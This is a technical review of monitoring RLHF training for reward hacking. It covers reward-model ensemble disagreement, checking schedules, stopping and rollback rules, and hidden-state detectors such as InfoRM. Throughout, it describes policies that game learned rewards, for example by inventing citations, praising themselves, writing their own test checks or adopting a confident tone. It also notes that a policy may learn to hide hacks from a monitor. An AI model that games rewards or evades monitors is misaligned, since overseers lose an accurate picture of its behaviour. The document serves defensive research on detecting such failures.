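Afrin and Shihab measured the effective size of ensembles drawn from five reward models. Three were versions of DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, and the other two came from the Gemma and Mistral families. A reward model from the Llama family served as the anchor. Their four-member ensemble, made up of two DeBERTa models, the Gemma model and the Mistral model, had an effective size of 1.56 on responses from one small language model and 1.49 on responses from another. These values correspond to an average correlation between members of 0.52 to 0.56.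 Noise in the Llama anchor would make the true effective size larger than these estimates, while errors that the anchor shares with the members would make it smaller.

Increasing the ensemble from one member to four still helped. With 32 candidates per prompt, the winning response was overrated by 0.80 instead of 1.19 for the first language model, and by 0.69 instead of 1.27 for the second. The quality lost relative to the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first model and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

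A second audit used math problems with known answers instead of a learned anchor. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible ensembles of the five reward models on the same candidates. The full ensemble picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single members did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It chose a correct answer on only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had one among the 32 candidates. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement or weighting members by their error covariance did not reliably beat the plain mean of the scores.

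Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that these audits are small. The first used 200 test prompts and only one four-member ensemble, and it includes no confidence interval for the effective size. Both of its two-member ensembles used only DeBERTa models, so it cannot show whether mixing model families reduces the correlation. In the second, the language model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems. Neither audit used large, current models to generate responses.

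Larger studies of language models have found similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items with 100 human labels each, the models' average error correlation was 0.39 and the panel's effective size was 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Simulated panels of ten human annotators had an effective size of 5.8 on the same items.

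Ambiguous items, where the majority label is itself noisy, could explain some of that correlation, but the effective size was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. When Kohli had the nine models choose the better of two responses from RewardBench, a task much closer to reward modeling, the effective size was 1.99. Using different model families made little difference. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

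Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Part of the excess may occur because some wrong options are more tempting than others, not because developers built the models in similar ways.

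The agreement was higher between models from the same company and rose with accuracy. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Better reward models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

Two further results involve numerical predictions, which are more like reward scores. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. Among models of average accuracy from different companies, differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models on 568 forecasting questions. Both figures may overstate how much error the models share, because the human ratings and one-time outcomes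 used to measure error are themselves noisy.

None of these studies measured an ensemble whose members differ only in random seed. Such members share a pretrained network and all their preference labels, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be less correlated than those of models from different companies.

### What disagreement still reveals

Disagreement among the reward models reflects the errors they don't share. The same studies show that this can be informative, even though much of the error is shared.

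Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. When at least one judge dissented, the majority verdict was right only 63.1% of the time. A person who reviewed every item with a dissenting judge would have read 68% of the items and found 90% of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, missing the 29 that were unanimous. Reading the same number of items at random would have found about 68% of the errors. Disagreement among the judges also rose with disagreement among the human annotators (rank correlation 0.30), so it helps identify items on which people are divided.

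In Zerhoudi's survey experiment, disagreement was better at identifying invalid estimates of the difference between two countries than invalid estimates for a single country. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than 10 percentage points off. An invalid estimate had more disagreement than a valid one 87% of the time for differences, but only 71% of the time for single countries. About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so subtracting one country from another canceled it and left less error for disagreement to miss.

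The same cancellation applies to pairs of responses. If all members overrate confident answers, the bias has little effect on a comparison between two equally confident ones. But it does affect the comparison when the policy has become confident and the reference response from the starting policy is hesitant. Comparing outputs with a reference therefore removes each member's arbitrary constant, but not a shared error that the policy has learned to exploit.

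Estimates with low disagreement can still be wrong, even where disagreement is informative. Zerhoudi simulated sending the 20% of country comparisons with the most disagreement to people for checking. Among the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict, the share of invalid estimates fell from 63.7% to 54.8%, so most were still invalid. Disagreement may be a weaker signal of error in language reward models. Gleave and Irving found a rank correlation of at most 0.36 between disagreement and error in these models, and in a small preference-training pilot, Afrin and Shihab found no reliable benefit from selecting prompts with high disagreement.

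A developer can check how many reward errors disagreement misses by collecting anchor labels for outputs at every level of disagreement, including the lowest. Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting disagreement against measured error and looking for outputs with low disagreement and high error, which an alarm would miss. Labeling only the outputs that set off the alarm would leave these cases out of the data.

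High-disagreement outputs need human review too, because the majority may be wrong about them. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies ensembles of language-model judges that score responses against written criteria, warns that filtering out the responses on which judges disagree most could discard one in which a single judge has correctly flagged a safety problem that the others missed. Sending these responses to a person instead preserves that judge's flag.

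## Watching disagreement while the policy trains

A single disagreement score is hard to interpret, because a variance of 0.8 may be ordinary for one set of reward models and extreme for another. To use disagreement as an alarm, a developer needs a baseline and repeated measurements to compare with it. The developer can get the baseline by scoring the starting policy's outputs before training begins.

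### The monitoring procedure

The developer first sets aside perhaps 1,000 prompts that the policy will not train on and draws several responses to each from the starting policy. Some of these serve as reference responses. Every ensemble member scores all the responses, and for each non-reference response the developer computes the variance, across members, of its lead in score over the references. The distribution of these variances is the baseline.

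At each checkpoint, the developer samples new responses to the same prompts with the same temperature and length limit. The same frozen members score them, and the developer compares three numbers with the baseline:

- the mean disagreement
- the upper tail, for example the share of responses with more disagreement than 95% of the baseline responses had (this share is 5% at the start)
- the share of responses with both high reward and high disagreement, again with thresholds taken from the baseline.

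The share of responses with both high reward and high disagreement can grow simply because reward rises in any successful run, pushing more responses over the reward threshold. It also helps to record the fraction of high-reward responses that have high disagreement.

Scoring a second, independent batch from the starting policy also helps, because the difference between the two batches shows how much the numbers vary when the policy hasn't changed.

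The threshold can be set on outputs from before training, as *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) did when testing monitors on coding models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The paper set each monitor's threshold to flag 2% of the successful, honest attempts the models made before that training. One benchmark had 187 such attempts, so only about four lay above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 5%. The other had 596, which gives a steadier estimate.

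The same experiment illustrates why the prompts should stay fixed. On the larger benchmark, the monitors seemed to catch one model's cheating more often than another's. The difference mostly disappeared on the 70 tasks where every model cheated, so it came largely from which tasks each model cheated on. A change in the mix of prompts between two checkpoints could similarly produce a false trend in disagreement.

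### What the readings suggest

No pattern in the three numbers proves that the policy is hacking the reward. Each one is a reason to read certain outputs.

| Change from the baseline | Possible causes | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and tail both rise | The policy has moved to unfamiliar outputs in general, good or bad | A random sample of outputs |
| Mean is steady, tail grows | A new behavior on a few kinds of prompt | The outputs with the most disagreement, grouped by prompt |
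| More high-reward outputs have high disagreement | Some members overrate a behavior that the policy is learning | These outputs first |
| Disagreement is flat, reward rises | Real improvement, or an error that all members share | Random high-reward outputs, with outside labels |
| Disagreement falls | More familiar outputs, or one template that all members like | Outputs from many prompts side by side |

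New but harmless behavior can produce any of the first three patterns. Suppose the preference data contain only short answers in prose, and the policy learns to add a worked calculation when a user asks about a loan. The ensemble members were not trained on such answers and may disagree widely on their scores, even if every calculation is correct. A person can quickly tell whether the behavior is harmless by reading ten of the answers. The developer can then record it as benign, or send some of the outputs to labelers so that the reward models learn to score them.

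Flat disagreement is harder to interpret, because a shared error leaves no trace in the spread.

### How disagreement grew in the T5 experiments

The most direct evidence on disagreement during training comes from the 2023 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Their reward models were versions of T5, a Google language model, with up to 3 billion parameters. Even the largest is small and old by current standards, so the results show what can happen but don't predict what will happen with a current model.

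They studied three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding unsupported claims. They trained the reward models for the first two tasks on human preferences, and those for news summaries on examples labeled for whether one text follows from another. The 25 reward models for each task and size differed only in their random seeds and were about equally accurate on held-out data.

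Their agreement weakened once one model began to select outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues let one reward model pick the best of n Reddit summaries and had the other models score its choice. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the average scores were:

| Candidates n | Model that made the choice | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
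| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At n = 64, the reward model that chose the response scored it 0.53 higher than models from other pretraining runs did, but only 0.25 higher than models from its own pretraining run did. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have shown less than half of that gap.

The gap grows with n in proportion to the reward. In every row after the first, the gain measured by models from other pretraining runs is about 76% of the gain measured by the selecting model. For models from the same pretraining run, it is about 89%. Best-of-n only chooses among the starting policy's outputs, so selection alone produces this growth and the policy does not change.

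A developer who trains on one member and monitors with the others should expect the same effect, so a widening gap is normal. A fall in the confirmed share of the gain, for example from 76% to 50%, would be better evidence that the policy has found something that only the training reward model scores highly. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test whether such a fall works as an alarm.

They also tracked disagreement during policy training. Every 2,000 steps of a 20,000-step run, they sampled five summaries for each validation prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training went on. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower for pairs from different pretraining runs.

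Part of such a fall can occur without the reward models becoming less accurate. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that responses to the same prompt become more alike late in policy training, and that a reward model often gives them nearly identical scores. When five summaries are almost equally good, small differences decide their order, so two reward models can rank them differently. Scoring each response against references from the starting policy avoids this problem, because the references do not become more alike as the policy trains.

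The experiment shows that disagreement can grow when a policy trains against one member of the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't set an alarm threshold or count false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show how well an alarm would work.

### Hacks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies on whole ensembles and scored the results with a larger T5 reward model. These scores measure how useful the ensemble is as a reward, but they may also indicate which hacks its members would disagree about. The scores below are for the assistant task with the smallest reward models. Each ensemble had five members and used their mean as the reward.

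| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakens, the policy trained with a single reward model gets worse immediately. The policy trained with the ensemble whose members have different pretraining seeds also gets worse eventually, but later than the others. The larger evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may not have detected all of the decline. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a general language model, to judge which response was better, they found more reward hacking.

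They identified five hacks that the ensembles did not prevent:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8% of the replies in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble, the share was about 50%.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but far shorter ones than the policy now wrote.
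- Reddit summaries copied more. The longest passage shared with the original post doubled in length.
- News summaries became very short. A short summary makes fewer claims that could turn out to be unsupported.
- News summaries dropped numbers, for the same likely reason.

Policies trained on individual members mostly changed in the same direction, which is why averaging did not help. Lists were a partial exception, since the share of list-formatted outputs rose to about 50% for only three of the five members. The other two may have scored lists lower, in which case a monitor might have detected some disagreement. But they may also have scored lists highly, and the policies trained on them may have failed to discover the format.

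Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles give good uncertainty estimates near the boundary between preferred and rejected outputs but can underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. This can happen with a summary twice as long as any labeled one.

All five hacks were visible in simple statistics. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reply length, the share of lists, the amount of copying and the share of numbers during training, and compared them with the preference data. These statistics take almost no compute, so a developer can log them next to disagreement, but they only cover features that somebody thought to count.

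The 2026 tests by Fein and colleagues and by Afrin and Shihab confirm that different reward models share many errors. But the likely hacks have changed. Some newer reward models penalize length, so a policy trained on one of them may write responses that are too short. The tests used fixed sets of responses and did not track disagreement during training.

### Four evaluators and one falling accuracy curve

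An experiment from January 2026 followed a policy trained on rewards from several models from different families. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, without using the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

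Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% with the policy acting as its own evaluator. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became full of claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeatedly restated the final answer.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards of four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy again fell late in training while the average reward rose. They report that the policy again found templates that most evaluators scored highly.

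The paper reports the average reward and the accuracy for this experiment, but not the spread between the four evaluators, so the reported results can't show whether disagreement would have given a warning before the collapse.

The formula limits how much the evaluators could have disagreed at the end of training. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so if the average over four evaluators is −0.05, no single evaluator can be below −0.2, and each must give "Yes" a probability of at least 82%. If one evaluator had given "Yes" a probability of 1%, the average could not have been above −1.15. A policy that pushes this reward close to its maximum must therefore get a high probability from every evaluator, which leaves little spread. Any warning would have had to come earlier, while some evaluators still gave "Yes" a low probability.

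This suggests keeping some ensemble members out of the reward. When Rentschler and Roberts trained the same policy on single frozen evaluators, accuracy peaked and then declined with the SmolLM and Gemma models, so the evaluators did not all fail at the same pace. If a policy trains on one evaluator, the others can be used to monitor it without affecting what it learns. They may still share the training evaluator's weaknesses, but training no longer pushes the policy to satisfy all of them at once.

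The models used for monitoring should also be frozen. In this ensemble, one evaluator changed along with the policy, so a change in the spread could have come from that evaluator rather than from the policy's outputs.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small fraction of problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that fraction was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. A developer who has some checkable tasks can also use them to monitor training, by plotting accuracy on those tasks next to disagreement.

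### How often to check

The interval between checks should depend on how early hacking can start and how fast it spreads. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured when hacking started in 325 training runs on programming problems. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using 33 combinations of model, problem order and training settings, which they call recipes. They left one of two known loopholes open. One let the model write the test function that graded its own code, and the other let it pass by hard-coding the examples shown in the problem. Because the loopholes were known, a program could label every output as correct, hacking or other.

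They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs were hacks. It varied a great deal between recipes, and a policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach it earlier. Drawing more outputs per problem or putting easy problems first could make the onset earlier. Four problem orders they chose with the help of a simulator delayed it by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

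The onset also varied when only the random seed changed. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. The average error was 23.5%. One recipe had zero error, most likely because its typical run never reached the onset and they recorded the last step instead. Without that recipe, the average was about 27%. The largest error for any recipe was 45%.

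So if five earlier runs had a median onset at step 200, a developer should start checking near the beginning and continue at regular intervals, because waiting until step 180 isn't safe. The median of five further runs could easily fall near step 150, and an individual run can be earlier still. The simulator predicted the median more accurately than five real runs did, with an error of 11.3%, but it learned from runs in which a program had already labeled the hacks, whereas a disagreement alarm is meant to catch hacks that nobody has described yet.

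Onset at 50% is also too late for an alarm, since half of the outputs are already bad. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a better idea of the time available. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from a language-model judge and added a bonus for a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or self-praising answers. They dated the onset to the point where the bonus had visibly raised the reward and the biased behavior had become common among high-scoring outputs.

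Six of the eight settings led to hacking. It began as early as step 68, for a bias toward phrases of blessing in health answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task. Hacking tended to begin earlier when the biased behavior already accompanied good answers at the start of training. In all but one run, the behavior increased by at least 40% in the 100 steps after hacking began. If that means percentage points and the growth is steady, the behavior could increase by about 10 points between checks made every 25 steps, while checks made every 100 steps could miss most of the rise.

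Training steps are not comparable between experiments because they involve different numbers of outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues mostly used 32 outputs per step, so their 2,000-step interval covered 64,000 outputs. Deng and colleagues used 256 by default, and their average run lasted about 230 steps, or roughly 59,000 outputs. With a 2,000-step interval, such a run would end before the first check. It is safer to schedule checks by the number of outputs or by the KL divergence from the starting policy, and to check more often when either the reward or the KL divergence begins to climb quickly.

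Frequent checks can require a lot of extra generation. With 256 outputs per step, 25 steps of training generate 6,400 outputs. A check run once in that time, with four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, would add 4,000, an increase of more than 60%. One compromise is to score a few hundred training outputs every few steps, which requires no extra generation, and to run the full check on the fixed prompts less often. Disagreement measured on the training outputs is noisier because their prompts keep changing.

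### Single flags and run-level averages

Most flags will be false alarms while hacks are rare. Take an invented example in which 1% of 10,000 outputs are hacks. The monitor flags 60% of the hacks and 5% of the good outputs:

- 100 outputs are hacks, and the monitor flags 60 of them.
- 9,900 outputs are good, and the monitor flags 495 of them.

Of the 555 flags, 60 (about 11%) mark real hacks. A developer who stopped the run or discarded the output at every flag would be wrong almost nine times out of ten. But reading 20 flags chosen at random would still turn up at least one hack about 90% of the time, provided the reader recognizes it.

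The total number of flags contains information that no single flag does. If h is the share of hacks among all outputs, the expected share of flags in this example is

0.05 + 0.55h.

With no hacks it is 5%, and with 10% hacks it is 10.5%. The table shows what a developer would see in a check of 1,000 outputs:

| Share of hacks | Expected flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0% |
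| 1% | 55.5 | 11% |
| 5% | 77.5 | 39% |
| 10% | 105 | 57% |

If the outputs are independent and none are hacks, the number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 7. A rise from 50 to 55.5 would therefore go unnoticed, but a rise to 77.5 is four standard deviations and would stand out, even though most individual flags would still be false. An average over the run can be more useful than single flags because false alarms occur at a roughly constant rate, which the developer can subtract as a baseline, while hacks add to the count as they spread.

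Sampling more outputs makes it possible to detect smaller changes. The developer in this example would need about 14,000 outputs to detect a 1% share of hacks at three standard deviations, even with a perfectly known baseline. Slightly raised counts at several checkpoints in a row provide similar evidence.

The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. If harmless novelty raises it to 6%, the count rises as much as it would if nearly 2% of outputs were hacks. The calculation also assumes that the monitor flags hacks more often than good outputs. If all members reward a hack equally, the monitor may flag it at the same 5% rate as good outputs, and the count then stays at 50 however far the hack spreads.

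Comparing checkpoints also helps a person or program that reads the outputs. Wang and colleagues tested two monitors that judged the training record step by step, and both missed the hacking in three of six runs. An AI agent found hacking in all six. It compared early checkpoints with late ones, formed a guess about the shortcut, and then searched for the step where it began. A single self-praising answer can look unremarkable, but an increase from almost none at step 50 to a thousand at step 500 stands out. The agent did not use an ensemble, but high-disagreement outputs from two checkpoints would be a natural place for it to start.

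### Monitors that read one model's hidden states

A different kind of monitor uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) took models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned one version of each on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that turn activations into a smaller set of features that are mostly zero, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart. The monitor computes a probability of hacking at every token and averages it over the response.

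They then tested the monitor on versions of the models fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of hacks it finds, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama and toward the end in Qwen, so a rule that reads only the first tokens would suit Llama but not Qwen.

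A disagreement monitor needs several reward models but no examples of hacking and no access to the policy's internals, so it can run on saved text. A hidden-state monitor needs only one model, but it requires access to that model's activations and examples of both hacking and normal behavior. It can flag a response before it is complete.

Ensembles and hidden-state monitors also miss different hacks. A hidden-state monitor does not depend on the reward models' scores, so it could detect a hack that every ensemble member rewards, but it may miss a new kind of hack that does not resemble its training examples. An ensemble can react to a new hack without any examples, but only if its members disagree about it. Wilhelm and colleagues tested models after supervised fine-tuning, not during reinforcement learning, when the activations may drift away from those the classifier learned. A developer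 would have to recheck the classifier on labeled outputs from later checkpoints.

Either signal becomes less useful as an independent alarm once it is part of the reward. Huang and colleagues found that the policy's deeper hidden states track human preferences and reward scores. They feed those states into the reward model to improve it, so the policy trains on a score that already includes this information. Deng and colleagues warn more generally that a policy rewarded for passing a hack monitor may learn to hide its hacks. Other researchers have kept their detector outside the reward and used the reward model's internal representation to decide when to stop a run.

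## Stopping or rolling back a run when disagreement rises

When disagreement triggers an alarm, a developer can read the flagged outputs while training continues. A stopping rule halts the run before anyone reviews the outputs, so the policy doesn't move further toward ones that may be bad. Setting the rule in advance helps because the reward is usually still rising when disagreement crosses the threshold, which gives developers an obvious reason to continue the run.

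### The parts of the rule

A complete rule specifies four things:

- a baseline, here the share of high-disagreement responses at the start, which is 5% by definition
- a threshold for that share, such as 8%
- the number of consecutive checks that must exceed the threshold, such as two
- the action that follows: pause the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or ask people for labels.

The threshold has to be high enough that sampling noise alone won't cross it. With 1,000 responses per check, a reading of 6% is hard to tell from 5%. The threshold usually has to be higher still, because disagreement also grows in healthy runs as the reward rises. The best guide is the highest level of disagreement that earlier runs reached while people still judged their outputs good, and without such runs the threshold is a guess.

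Waiting for a second consecutive breach removes most false alarms caused by noise. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false breach, a run with 20 checks would have a 64% chance of at least one, but only about a 4% chance of two in a row. Real checks reuse the same prompts on a slowly changing policy, so their errors are correlated and the benefit is smaller. Waiting also doesn't prevent false alarms caused by harmless novelty, which is still there at the next check.

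Pausing is the easiest action to reverse, because the developer keeps the current checkpoint and can resume from it after reading some outputs. If the developer rolls back instead, the last checkpoint before disagreement first crossed the threshold is the natural choice. But a hack often starts before it appears in enough outputs to push disagreement over the threshold, so the developer should also compare outputs from one or two earlier checkpoints.

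Rolling back does not repair the reward models, so if training resumes from the earlier checkpoint with the same ones, the policy will probably learn the same hack again. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* found that reverting to an earlier checkpoint performed worse than a modified policy update. A rollback therefore makes most sense at the end of a run, or before the developer collects new labels and refits the reward models.

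Stopping a little early or late may sacrifice little of the possible gain. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues measured, a policy stopped at either half or one and a half times the distance d of the peak keeps 75% of the peak gain. At twice the distance, none of the gain remains. If the developer saved checkpoints and knows which one to return to, a late stop wastes only compute. Stopping early gives up the improvement that the policy would still have made, and the developer doesn't find out how large it would have been.

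### Three invented runs

Suppose a developer checks three runs every 50 steps and intervenes in a run when more than 8% of its responses have high disagreement at two consecutive checks. The table lists this percentage as "share". "Quality" is the percentage of comparisons with the starting policy that the new policy would win if people judged them. The developer does not know the quality during training.

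| Step | Invented citations: share | Quality | Worked calculations: share | Quality | Confident tone: share | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 56 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3 | 56 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 61 | 8.9 | 60 | 5.6 | 61 |
| 150 | 6.8 | 64 | 9.6 | 64 | 5.5 | 62 |
| 200 | 9.2 | 63 | 9.8 | 67 | 5.2 | 57 |
| 250 | 13.5 | 57 | 9.7 | 69 | 5.0 | 49 |
| 300 | 24.0 | 44 | 9.5 | 70 | 4.8 | 41 |

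(The rows after a stop show what would have happened if training had continued.)

In the first run, the policy learns to support its answers with invented citations, which three of the five ensemble members reward. The share exceeds 8% at steps 200 and 250, so the rule stops the run at step 250. The developer reads the outputs, finds the citations and rolls the run back to step 150, where quality was 64%. The delay wastes 100 steps of compute. Without the rule, quality would have been 44% at the end of the run.

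In the second run, the policy learns to add correct calculations to its answers. The ensemble members disagree about them because the preference data contained none. The run stops at step 150, and an automatic rollback to step 50 would leave the policy at 55% quality instead of the 70% it could have reached. If the run only pauses, a person can recognize the calculations as harmless and let the run continue. Every later check then exceeds the 8% threshold, so the developer could leave answers with calculations out of the count and keep the threshold for the rest. This is safer than raising the threshold for all answers.

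In the third run, all five members overrate a confident tone. The win rate peaks at 62% and falls to 41%, while the share never exceeds 5.6%. A threshold low enough to stop this run would also have stopped the run with worked calculations at step 100, while it was still improving. The developer therefore needs outside labels to detect the decline. Two hundred human comparisons at a checkpoint measure the win rate with a standard error of about 3.5 points, probably enough to notice the fall from 62% to 49%.

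An automatic rollback gains 20 points in the first run and loses 15 in the second. If these amounts are typical, rolling back at every alarm is better than ignoring the alarms only when more than 15/(20 + 15), or 43%, of them are real. Pausing instead avoids both the loss from ignoring a real alarm and the loss from rolling back on a false one, but the developer has to do some reading.

### How long to wait before stopping

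Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, simulated a similar rule for a computing platform that runs many customers' training jobs. The rule uses an evaluation score, such as a benchmark result, instead of disagreement. It stops a job after the score falls k times in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs, quality peaked 55–75% of the way through and then declined, while in the other 40% it rose until the end.

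With k = 2 and a check after every 15% of the job, the rule stopped 99% of hacking jobs and 1.5% of healthy ones. Stopping jobs at a fixed point ended about 65% of the healthy ones. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off stopped only 38% of hacking jobs, because the loss levels off in healthy jobs too.

The rule stopped 127 jobs with k = 1 and 93 with k = 2. With k = 4 or more, it stopped at most two, probably because a job that peaks at 60% has only two or three checks left, too few for four falls in a row. Checking three times as often, after every 5% of the job, saved 24% of the planned compute, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%.

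Real runs can have just as few checks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, describes a run with a check every five steps, and the released model came from iteration 29. A rule that waited for three breaches would have used half of the checks before that point. The check was a reward-model score on held-out prompts. A score from the same model that supplies the reward can show whether a gain carries over to new prompts, but not whether the reward model is wrong.

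Zhang and colleagues tested the rule under favorable conditions. Their score was the simulated true quality plus noise, and they designed the hacking jobs so that this score would fall. The experiment shows how waiting and checking interact when the signal is good. Disagreement is a less direct signal because it can rise while quality is still improving, as it did in the run with worked calculations.

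### The closest tested case

No published study seems to have used reward-model disagreement to decide when to stop a run and reported how well that worked. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures disagreement as the standard deviation of several reward models' scores, but uses it to detect unfamiliar responses. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) chooses among checkpoints using the policy's uncertainty instead. It scores each checkpoint by the average reward on the recent training samples to which the policy assigned the lowest probabilities. If a learned reward model is wrong about those samples, this method can favor the checkpoint that best exploits the error.

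Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues hint indirectly at how well a stopping rule based on disagreement would work. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 ruined an assistant policy trained on the mean score of five small reward models with different fine-tuning seeds. Subtracting the standard deviation across members from the reward raised the final score only from 0.04 to 0.24. Either the members disagreed little about the hacked outputs, or the amount subtracted was too small to matter. In the first case, a stopping rule based on the same five members would have had little to detect.

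Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report the closest experiment in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They stopped a run using a detector based on the internal representation of a single reward model, called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers, from which a small network predicts the reward. Training penalizes the information in the vector, so the vector should keep mainly what helps predict human preferences.

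The detector compares the policy's responses with those of the starting policy in four steps:

1. InfoRM turns responses from both policies into vectors.
2. From the starting policy's vectors, the developer computes a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
3. For each new response with vector s, the developer computes the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). With a single number this is just the squared distance from the mean in standard deviations. In general, a shift counts for more in a direction in which the starting policy's responses hardly vary.
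4. If the starting policy's vectors follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the developer can compute how rarely the starting policy would produce such a large distance. A response counts as an outlier if that probability is below a cutoff such as 1%.

With 128 numbers, for example, d² averages 128 and the 1% cutoff is about 168. The share of outliers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). It serves the same purpose as the share of high-disagreement responses in the invented runs, except that it should start near 1%.

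Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark responses that were repetitive, overcautious or off the topic. Across 15 datasets and four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, InfoRM's vectors for these responses were far from those for the starting policy's responses, while the vectors for the trained policy's normal responses stayed close. In runs with an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. An earlier version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024), used a different index, based on clusters of responses. That index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. *InfoRM* acknowledges that the index reacts with some delay.

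Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B with an ordinary reward model and used MOP to stop the run early. GPT-4 compared each policy with the model before RLHF, and the policy stopped early had a higher win rate than one trained to the end or one trained with a KL penalty. The win rates appear only in a chart without printed values. The description of the test doesn't give the MOP threshold or how many times MOP had to cross it before training stopped, so other developers cannot copy the rule exactly or judge how sensitive the result is to those choices.

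The comparison in which early stopping beat the KL penalty also covers only two sets of prompts, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, which mostly test helpfulness. The penalty helped much more on prompts that test harmlessness. In a separate comparison on such prompts, the policy trained on InfoRM beat the one trained on the ordinary reward model by 63.6% to 7.6%, with the rest tied. Adding a KL penalty when training on the ordinary reward model narrowed the result to 34.9% against 28.4%. The penalty brought no such improvement on Anthropic-Helpful.

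Some of the design can also be used with disagreement as the signal. The policy trained on one reward model while the signal came from another, the starting policy supplied the baseline, and the developers acted on the share of outputs flagged rather than on individual flags. But the result does not show that disagreement would rise at the right time. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so they restrict the method to InfoRM, whereas a typical ensemble is made up of ordinary reward models.

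Like other monitors that use hidden states, MOP does not depend on the ensemble members' scores, so it might have given a warning in the run with the confident tone. But MOP also stays low if InfoRM's vector for a confident wrong answer is similar to its vector for a good one.

### A guarantee based on the angle between two rewards

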